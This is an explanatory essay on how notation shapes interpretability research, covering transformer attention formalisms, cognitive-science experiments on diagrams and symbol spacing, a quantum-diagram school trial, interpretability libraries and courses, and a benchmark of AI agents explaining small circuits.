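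The two accounts mostly describe different tasks. An induction head copies a token that has already appeared, while the regression model has to produce a number that may not be in the prompt. But their mechanisms overlap. Von Oswald and colleagues put each $x$ and its $y$ in the same token. When they put them in separate tokens, an early layer had to join the pairs, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. They argued that induction heads could be a special case of their mechanism, but this doesn't show that language models use gradient descent for other tasks.

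### A fractal in the residual stream

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues began with the data instead of the network. They used computational mechanics, a theory from the study of dynamical systems, to work out what a perfect predictor would need to track.

A hypothetical machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each other letter with probability 0.1. Then it stays in that state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules but has seen no letters should give each state a probability of 1/3. After the observer sees an "a", the probabilities become 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. After the machine's possible move, they become 0.66 for A and 0.17 each for B and C.

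Such a set of three probabilities is called a belief state. It corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each letter moves every point towards one corner, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this for every possible text can produce a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would hold these belief states in its residual stream. They trained a small transformer on text from a three-state process, fitted a linear map from its internal vectors to the triangle, and found the fractal. With another process, the pattern appeared only when they combined the vectors from several layers.

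This is the clearest case here of a formalism leading people to an observation. The researchers derived a very specific shape before they looked for it, and someone inspecting attention heads one by one would have had little reason to plot the vectors this way. But the theory describes the best possible predictions for a given source of text, so it isn't another way of writing the transformer. It gives the same target for any network that predicts well and doesn't explain how a network reaches that target.

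That still required an account of attention. A transformer combines earlier tokens in parallel, while the exact calculation updates the belief one token at a time. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues adjusted the equations to fit the parallel computation. They could then predict the attention pattern of a one-layer model and the vectors its OV circuit writes. Researchers used the two formalisms to answer different questions about the same model, and in this case the formalisms worked better together. Neither study shows that large language models track belief states for ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden process.

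### Roles and fillers

Many interpretability researchers describe a model's internal vector as a sum of vectors for separate concepts. A plain sum doesn't preserve order. If "actor" is $(1,2)$ and "chef" is $(3,1)$, their sum is $(4,3)$ whether the actor sees the chef or the chef sees the actor.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose using an older formalism from cognitive science, the tensor product representation. It combines each word, or filler, with a vector for its role in the sentence:

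$$h=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i.$$

With $(1,0)$ for the subject role and $(0,1)$ for the object role, the sentences "the actor sees the chef" and "the chef sees the actor" become, leaving out the verb,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying either matrix by $(1,0)$ recovers the subject.

The researchers fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to the vectors that six models produced for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It captured over 90% of the variation in three models designed to represent whole sentences, and over 60% in three language models. The researchers also replaced the internal vector with the formula's version in small networks trained to copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and the output was still correct 99.97% of the time.

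They used the fitted formula to build versions of four standard tools without training each one separately. These included linear probes, which are classifiers that read a property such as the subject out of a vector, and a sparse autoencoder with one feature for each pairing of a word and a role. They also calculated the expected results of activation patching, which works like path patching but replaces the whole vector at one layer and token. In all three language models, the calculated patches had nearly the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999.

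These results are consistent with the idea that vectors are sums of concepts, since the formula is itself a sum, and they may not require much more than that idea. In the patching experiments, each filler vector had 128 numbers, but the basic sentences used only 77 occupations and five verbs. With so few words, the formula is flexible enough to give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" completely unrelated vectors, as a plain list of concepts could.

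Unlike a list of unrelated vectors, the formula lets a word keep something in common across its roles, so it can cover pairings of words and roles that were left out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy tested this, and the formula still worked for the omitted pairings. It also raises the question of whether features that look separate in ordinary sparse autoencoders are really the same filler in different roles. So far, the researchers have specified the roles by hand and tested only lists and sentences with a fixed structure.

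## What do experiments show about notation and human reasoning?

The research groups that wrote the same networks in different ways also had different training and aims, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of notation. Psychologists can isolate it by giving similar people the same task in two notations. They have done this with puzzles and algebra, but apparently not yet with interpretability.

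*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains what a comparison of notations must hold fixed by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything that can be inferred from one can also be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy with one is quick and easy with the other. Arabic and Roman numerals are informationally but not computationally equivalent, and the effort claim is that this is often true of notations.

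Informational equivalence is a stricter condition than equivalent reformulation. For example, an attention head's merged QK matrix gives the same scores as its separate query and key matrices, but the merged matrix doesn't uniquely determine those two matrices.

### A pulley problem in sentences and in a diagram

Larkin and Simon's first example is a mechanics problem. A weight of 1 hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps to hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also holds up the second weight. The task is to find the second weight that makes the system balance.

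The first rope has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A, so it pulls the pulley down with a force of 2. The second rope must therefore have a tension of 2. It pulls up on both sides of pulley C with a total force of 4, and the first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 5.

Larkin and Simon split this reasoning into seven steps and wrote the problem as a list of formal statements, such as one saying that the first weight hangs from a certain rope. By their count, a simple program that searched the list in order would have to make 138 checks. The last step took 31 of them, because the program had to find the two ropes that hold the second weight and make sure no third rope held it.

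In the diagram version, every item has a location. The program can use everything at its current location at once, then move to one of at most two neighbouring locations, and the few possible wrong moves fail immediately. The list needs names for the ropes to show that two statements are about the same rope, but the diagram doesn't. Repeated letters in an index sum do the same job as those names, and a tensor diagram replaces the letters with wires.

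A geometry example shows a different benefit of diagrams. Two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines, and the task is to prove that the two triangles they form are identical in shape and size. The program started with 15 items and needed 41 steps to add 78 more, mostly points, segments and angles that a person would see at a glance in a drawing. The geometric reasoning then took five steps. Larkin and Simon conclude that the drawing saves people the work of finding and recognising things but leaves the inferences the same.

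These counts depend on the assumptions of the model that produced them. Larkin and Simon assume that seeing takes no effort, and a reader who indexed the ropes would need far fewer than 138 checks. They also warn that a diagram helps only people who have learned to use it, which they think explains why physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw. Feynman's audience in 1948 had much the same difficulty with his diagrams, whose rules nobody had taught them.

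### Equivalent puzzles

In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) studied the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between three poles. Their standard version has three disks and 27 possible arrangements. Players may move only one disk at a time, and only to a pole where it will be the largest. Players don't need to be told the third rule, that only the largest disk on a pole can move, because the other disks sit underneath it.

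Zhang and Norman changed how many of these rules people had to remember. In one version, people had to memorise all three. In another, cups of coffee replaced the disks, so breaking the rule about size would spill the coffee. The permitted moves were the same in both. Earlier studies of the puzzle had found that formally identical versions could differ greatly in difficulty, and Zhang and Norman designed their four experiments to separate the rules people held in memory from those built into the objects. String diagrams similarly reduce some of what people have to remember, since the labels on the wires show which boxes fit together.

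An equivalent version of a problem can also change what people try. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, found that different forms of tic-tac-toe led people to use different strategies. A well-known equivalent of the game shows why this might happen. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

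| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

On the grid, players can see that the centre lies on four lines, so it is an attractive first move. Players using a plain list of numbers would have to work out that 5 belongs to four winning sets. The notation does slightly more than save time, because it also affects which moves look promising, but the players are still pursuing a goal that somebody else set.

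### Spacing in algebra

The cleanest test changed only the gaps between symbols. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked 51 undergraduates whether equations such as this one were always true:

`a+b  *  c+d  =  c+d  *  a+b`

The equation is false because multiplication comes before addition. If the letters stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is $1+2\times3+4=11$ and the right side is $3+4\times1+2=9$. But the spacing makes it look as if the additions come first, which would make the two sides equal.

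Each student judged 240 test equations. The spacing agreed with the order of operations in some equations, conflicted with it in others, and was even in the rest. Half the equations would have the same answer even if a student wrongly did the additions first. Landy and Goldstone included these to check whether odd spacing simply made equations harder to read.

In an experiment by Landy and Goldstone, students were 38.7 percentage points more accurate with helpful spacing than with misleading spacing when the order of operations mattered, but only 2 points more accurate when it didn't. The larger gap appeared even though the instructions had reminded students of the correct order and they saw after every answer whether they were right. The analysis left out seven students who scored below 60% with even spacing, but the effect remained significant when Landy and Goldstone included them.

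This is very strong evidence that a formally irrelevant feature of the page can affect reasoning. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary notations, because few people design a notation to mislead. Choosing between matrices and diagrams also changes much more than spacing, so its effects could be larger or smaller.

### A quantum theory course in pictures

Coecke proposed a more ambitious comparison in 2009. Ten children aged six to ten would learn quantum theory in diagrams and compete with ten high-school teachers who used the standard notation. The side that solved the most problems in the shortest time would win. *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) describes a later plan to give the same tasks to high-school students, postgraduates and other groups, such as art students.

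The 2023 trial had only one group. Coecke and colleagues reported in 2026 that 54 UK school students completed an eight-week online course taught entirely in diagrams. There were 734 volunteers, and the organisers first picked 75 at random from those who met their conditions, which included having two hours a week to spare. Some withdrew and others took their places. The results may therefore apply more to keen students than to typical ones, although almost 80% said they had known little or nothing about quantum theory beforehand.

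The students had three weeks to do the exam at home, with a table of the diagram rules. Nearly all the questions came from past Oxford postgraduate exams, with simpler terms and without the parts on calculating probabilities. One question gave them a four-qubit circuit. In the standard notation, a student would have to multiply 16-by-16 matrices, but with the diagrams they needed only a few rules for merging and copying dots.

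*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, including the marks of all 54 students. These marks are less impressive than the published headline figures of an 82% pass rate and a 48% distinction rate.

| Result | All 54 students | After exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 (67%) | 82% |
| Got a distinction | 20 (37%) | 48%, or about 39% on another reading |

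The exclusions depended on a two-part screening question that essentially asked students to reproduce two definitions from the course. The organisers used it to identify people who had made very little effort, and they left anyone who got it wrong out of the headline figures. But students also had to answer it correctly to pass the exam, so the excluded students had failed, and it would be more natural to count them as failures than to remove them.

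The 48% is also ambiguous. In the paper's introduction it is a share of the students, but in the results section 82% passed, "of which 48% had a distinction". If it is a share of those who passed, only about 39% of the remaining students got distinctions. The full marks make this reading less likely. At most 36 students passed, and 48% of them is about 17, so at least three of the 20 students with distinctions would have had to fail one of the easiest questions in the exam.

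A bigger problem is that the trial had no control group learning quantum theory in the standard notation, though Coecke and his co-authors had acknowledged in 2023 that they would need control groups. The students also weren't tested on their knowledge before the course. The trial therefore shows that motivated teenagers can learn to solve hard problems with diagrams, but not how much the diagrams helped.

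The diagrams probably saved some teaching time. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, matrices appear in the school curriculum only in Further Mathematics, which 4.7% of A-level students in England's state schools took in 2021. But a comparison group could have been taught without matrices. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues mention the Quantum Quest, a five-week course for students aged 16 to 20 that uses vectors and the usual symbols for quantum states, and describes each operation by its effect on those states. A group that took a similar course and sat the same exam would have been a useful control.

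The people who ran the trial also had a stake in the method. Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, who wrote the university textbook on it, marked every exam. Quantinuum, where Coecke worked, funded the trial and uses the diagrams in its research. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues nevertheless declared no competing interests. The two markers graded anonymous exams independently, and a third marker settled ten large disagreements. Coecke gave higher marks than Kissinger on average, but the pass rate hardly depended on whose marks were used. It depended much more on which students were left out.

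### How researchers draw neural networks

Laboratory studies can control exactly what each person sees, but the neural network diagrams that researchers publish vary. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed twelve AI experts and asked them to sort example diagrams. The experts differed widely in how they drew diagrams, which ones they preferred and how they interpreted them.

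Diagrams in published papers vary just as much. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) took 40 diagrams from a sample of 114 papers at major conferences and found that no two had the same set of visual features. Just under half labelled the network's layers, and 42.5% showed an example input. The paper classified only four of the 40 as "mathematical" and 16 as "unorthodox". *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (2021) also describes very low consistency, even though the networks have precise mathematical definitions.

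Many of these drawings therefore fail Larkin and Simon's first test, because they contain different information. If only one of two diagrams shows the size of each layer, readers may draw different conclusions because of that information rather than the layout. The variety also makes it less likely that published figures lead the whole field to the same questions, although a drawing could still influence the person who made it. None of these studies measured whether people who used a particular kind of diagram noticed more about a network or proposed different explanations.

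### Solving problems and forming hypotheses

The experiments on puzzles and algebra support the effort claim well, but they are much weaker evidence for the agenda claim because the participants did not choose their problems. The same is true of the school trial. Coecke argues from history that the standard notation kept physicists from asking about teleportation, and an exam cannot test this because the examiners choose the questions.

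One exam question did require some invention. Three people share an entangled state, and the student has to devise a way for two of them to end up with an entangled pair. Another version of the question has no solution, and the diagrams can show why. But the students had already seen a simpler problem of this kind in a quiz, and Dündar-Coecke and colleagues give no success rate for the exam question.

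*How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system* comes closer to the way people form hypotheses. Participants learned two made-up operations and were asked to discover which one came first in a calculation. The spacing matched the hidden rule for one group, conflicted with it for another, and varied at random for a third. People in the first group were more likely to discover the rule, and they did so faster.

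This gives the exclusion claim a little support, since people were less likely to find the rule when the layout didn't point to it. But they knew there was a rule to find, and helpful spacing was in effect a hint. Researchers studying an unfamiliar network don't know in advance which layout will match its mechanism, or whether it has a simple one.

The evidence on open-ended discoveries is mostly historical. *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science*, by Cheng, Lowe and Scaife, reproduces diagrams that early physicists used to discover the conservation of momentum and energy in collisions. As with Feynman diagrams, nobody can rerun the discovery without the drawings to measure their effect.

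Interpretability researchers could run an experiment of this kind by having one group study an unexplained network through attention displays and another study it through QK and OV matrices, and recording what each group chose to investigate. Both groups would need plenty of practice with their notation first, or the result might reflect only which notation was more familiar.

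## How did particular notations become the default in interpretability?

Familiarity makes any notation easier to use, and since 2021 newcomers to interpretability have had many chances to practise with QK and OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues released exercises with their paper, and other people later built a software library and several courses that use the same vocabulary.

### Exercises and recordings

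The problem set on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread starts with the four matrices usually used to describe an attention head. The student identifies which two control where the head attends, then rewrites the head using only the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. Later exercises have the student fill in matrices by hand to make a virtual attention head and both kinds of induction head. None of the exercises use a trained model, so a student can become fluent in this way of dividing up a head before finding out how well it suits a real one.

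Elhage and colleagues also released PySvelte, a tool for making interactive displays. They published only a description of Garcon, the library they had used to access the internals of large models.

After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour reading of the paper. In it, he calls the paper the coolest he has worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He also wrote a glossary of the field and developed TransformerLens, a free library for looking inside language models.

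### What a library makes easy

TransformerLens gives names to the intermediate results of a model's computation. A researcher can attach a function, called a hook, to any of these names to read or change the numbers there. Suppose someone wants to switch off head 3 in layer 5 of GPT-2, counting from zero. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* gives the instruction, which runs at a point named `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`:

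`activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0`

At that point the twelve heads' outputs are still separate, so head 3 has its own place in the array. Ordinary software stacks them into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by the output matrix and returns only the total. To isolate head 3's output, the researcher would have to capture the stacked vector before the multiplication and know that head 3 occupies entries 192 to 255. The right place to capture it can also vary between models. Lloyd, who wrote another library, similarly points out that the fact-editing method ROME works with ordinary hooks only because of how Llama and GPT-2 happen to be programmed.

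TransformerLens includes the QK/OV notation in its code. Typing `attn.OV[3]` gives the OV matrix of head 3, and `attn.QK[3]` gives its QK matrix. The documentation page *transformer_lens.components* cites the 2021 paper for both definitions and includes an apology for multiplying the matrices in the opposite order.

The page defines the QK matrix as the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and states that nothing else about them affects the result. But the library also covers GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding and so has no single QK matrix per head. For that model, this product is generally exact only when a token attends to itself, at distance zero. The page doesn't mention this exception, so a user could easily take the matrix as a full description of where the head attends.

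Other libraries make different measurements easy. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives standard names to the outputs of whole layers, attention steps and MLP steps in more than 50 model variants. Dumas lists access to queries, keys, values and individual MLP neurons as future work.

| Task | TransformerLens | nnterp |
|---|---|---|
| Read the residual stream after a layer | One line | One line |
| Replace the output of a whole attention step | A short function | One line |
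| Switch off one head | A short function | Custom code |
| Get a head's QK matrix | One line | Custom code |

Researchers can always write the custom code, because nnterp runs on top of NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains that NNsight can express any experiment that ordinary PyTorch can. The libraries therefore support the effort claim but not the exclusion claim. People who use TransformerLens may well ask more questions about single heads, which would support the agenda claim, but nobody seems to have compared the two groups of users.

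### Defaults that rewrite the model

Until 2026, TransformerLens also rewrote a model's weights by default. When a user loaded GPT-2, the library merged the learned parts of layer normalization into the neighbouring matrices, much as Elhage and colleagues had done on paper. It also shifted some weights so that they averaged zero. The model's predictions stayed the same, but many of the numbers inside it changed. A user could therefore study an equivalent reformulation of GPT-2 without having chosen to.

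Larson announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (April 2026) that this rewriting is now optional. The new version also changes the preferred name for a layer's input from `hook_resid_pre`, which refers to the residual stream, to the plainer `hook_in`. The old names still work for now, and the migration guide keeps `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O`.

The reasons for the redesign were practical. Earlier versions translated every model into one standard transformer, so that researchers could write their code once and use it everywhere. But each new design took a lot of work to add, and Larson says that support "lagged behind the field". The library went from roughly two dozen families of models at its second version to 48 designs at its third, with early support for Mamba models, which don't use attention heads. Larson hopes to close the gap between the models the library supports and the "models people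 want to study". That gap is fairly good evidence that the software affected which networks were convenient to study, but it doesn't show whether the software affected people's ideas about them.

### Courses, and what nobody has counted

ARENA (2025), the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London that prepares people for technical AI safety work. BlueDot's *Unit 2*, from an online version of the course, introduces interpretability through TransformerLens and induction heads. *ARENA visual explainers*, an unofficial study guide, describes the key contrast in this chapter as "QK-style matching versus OV-style copying".

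Few people take the ARENA course in person. It had 29 participants in January and February 2026, and the next run had 26, according to ARENA's report on that run. But its graduates have gone on to research programmes and safety organisations, and its materials reach people who never attend. The syllabus has also broadened, and now teaches linear probes in a separate section from circuits. A probe needs only a model's internal vectors, not QK or OV matrices.

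University courses use the notation too. In *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) teach the 2021 paper alongside a later introduction by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, and remark that notation in the field "hasn't been particularly standardized". Ferrando's group, for instance, writes vectors as rows, so the matrices come in the opposite order, as they do in TransformerLens. Both versions separate where a head attends from what it writes, and this division has become more of a default than any particular set of symbols.

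Even the division isn't universal. McCormick (2025), in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, merges the query and key matrices into a product he calls $W^P$, for "pattern", and uses it to study what each head searches for. He presents the merged matrix as "a novel way" to interpret heads, but Elhage et al. and Dong et al. had each published the same product more than three years earlier.

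There is little other evidence on adoption. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls TransformerLens "a key practical tool", but this is a judgement, not a measurement. Nobody seems to have counted the users of QK and OV matrices and traced who taught them, as Kaiser did for Feynman diagrams. Citations and downloads would be poor substitutes, because many people cite the 2021 paper only for induction heads, and people can use TransformerLens without using `attn.QK`.

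### Groups with different training

Tensor and string diagrams reached interpretability largely through people who already used them in physics, such as Taylor and Coecke, much as Feynman diagrams had spread through Dyson's Princeton postdocs. It is less clear whether physics influenced the QK/OV notation. Loftus and colleagues describe Jared Kaplan, a co-author of the paper that introduced it, as a physicist. The paper credits him and three others with "especially important insights" but doesn't specify them, and it introduces its tensor products as the language of mathematicians.

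Two groups of researchers study language models but were trained differently, and this difference is better documented. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the older group to natural language processing (NLP), where researchers were analysing the insides of neural networks by 2016 and started a regular workshop in 2018. Chris Olah first used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, for work on image models. He wanted to distinguish work on circuits from the then-dominant method of highlighting the pixels that affected a model's answer.

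The newer group formed when Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they were worried about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw it. Popular guides for newcomers often started with literature from 2021 or 2022.

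The two groups measured somewhat different things. Researchers with a background in NLP compared BERT's attention with grammar, and they still draw more on linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. The newer group has concentrated on circuits and on how models change during training. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the research on induction heads went beyond earlier work because it explained how pairs of heads interact, rather than describing heads one at a time.

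But they also conclude that the newer group's methods directly continued the older ones. Both groups studied attention patterns, single neurons and the geometry of internal vectors, and the newer group sometimes reinvented the older group's tools. Nanda's guide, for example, credited activation patching to the 2022 paper that introduced ROME, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Several NLP researchers complained publicly about such oversights. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the clash eventually led to a productive exchange.

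This history is weak evidence that notation influenced what researchers asked. The two groups wrote attention differently, but they also differed in their aims, what they read and where they published. Any of these differences could explain why one group asked about grammar and the other about copying. Both groups also came across attention sinks, and they interpreted them in much the same way despite using different notations.

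### Writing the vocabulary into a prompt

AI agents now propose explanations of circuits too, and their instructions include the same vocabulary. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers with known circuits, which contained 163 attention heads and MLP layers in total. The networks came from short programs, but the researchers used versions retrained to have more natural weights.

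The agent studies one component at a time. It writes code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. The prompt defines a good hypothesis as one that specifies what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on and what it contributes downstream. The agent receives each network as a TransformerLens object, with that library's names for its parts.

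One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was very different from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly alike. The agent proposed that the layer detects "x". It then swapped the layer's outputs for "x" and another letter, and the network behaved almost exactly as if the letters themselves had been swapped.

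Khan and colleagues sorted components into five roles, such as "router" for a head that moves content between positions, but hid these labels until the agent had settled on its hypotheses, so as not to constrain its reasoning. They didn't take the same precaution with the division into components. An agent that must explain one head at a time has little room to propose that two heads share a function. This does no harm in networks built from known programs, where each component has a definite job, but it could in an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues warn that human researchers also tend to assume a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results.

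The results varied a lot between models:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Identified the network's task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The scores for role labels are less impressive than they look. Every attention head in this benchmark is either an "aggregator" or a "router", and most are aggregators. The most common label for an MLP layer is "mapper". Always guessing the most common label for each type of component would be right 64% of the time, only slightly less often than Qwen. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models averaged under 0.6 on them.

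More went wrong in testing hypotheses than in proposing them. In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code failed almost half the time, sometimes because it misused TransformerLens functions. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, an agent that worked without a prescribed procedure. With the same underlying model, it identified the task equally often but carried out a causal test in only 15 cases.

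The last trial used ten components of Llama-3-8B that are involved in adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks in the small networks, got seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it.

Khan and colleagues didn't vary the definition of a good hypothesis, so we can't tell from their results whether a different definition would have led the agents to different explanations. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving agents the same networks with differently worded prompts. But the agents would already be familiar with the field. Khan and colleagues left out the well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John because the models might have memorized the published answer, and models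 trained on the interpretability literature have probably picked up its vocabulary too.
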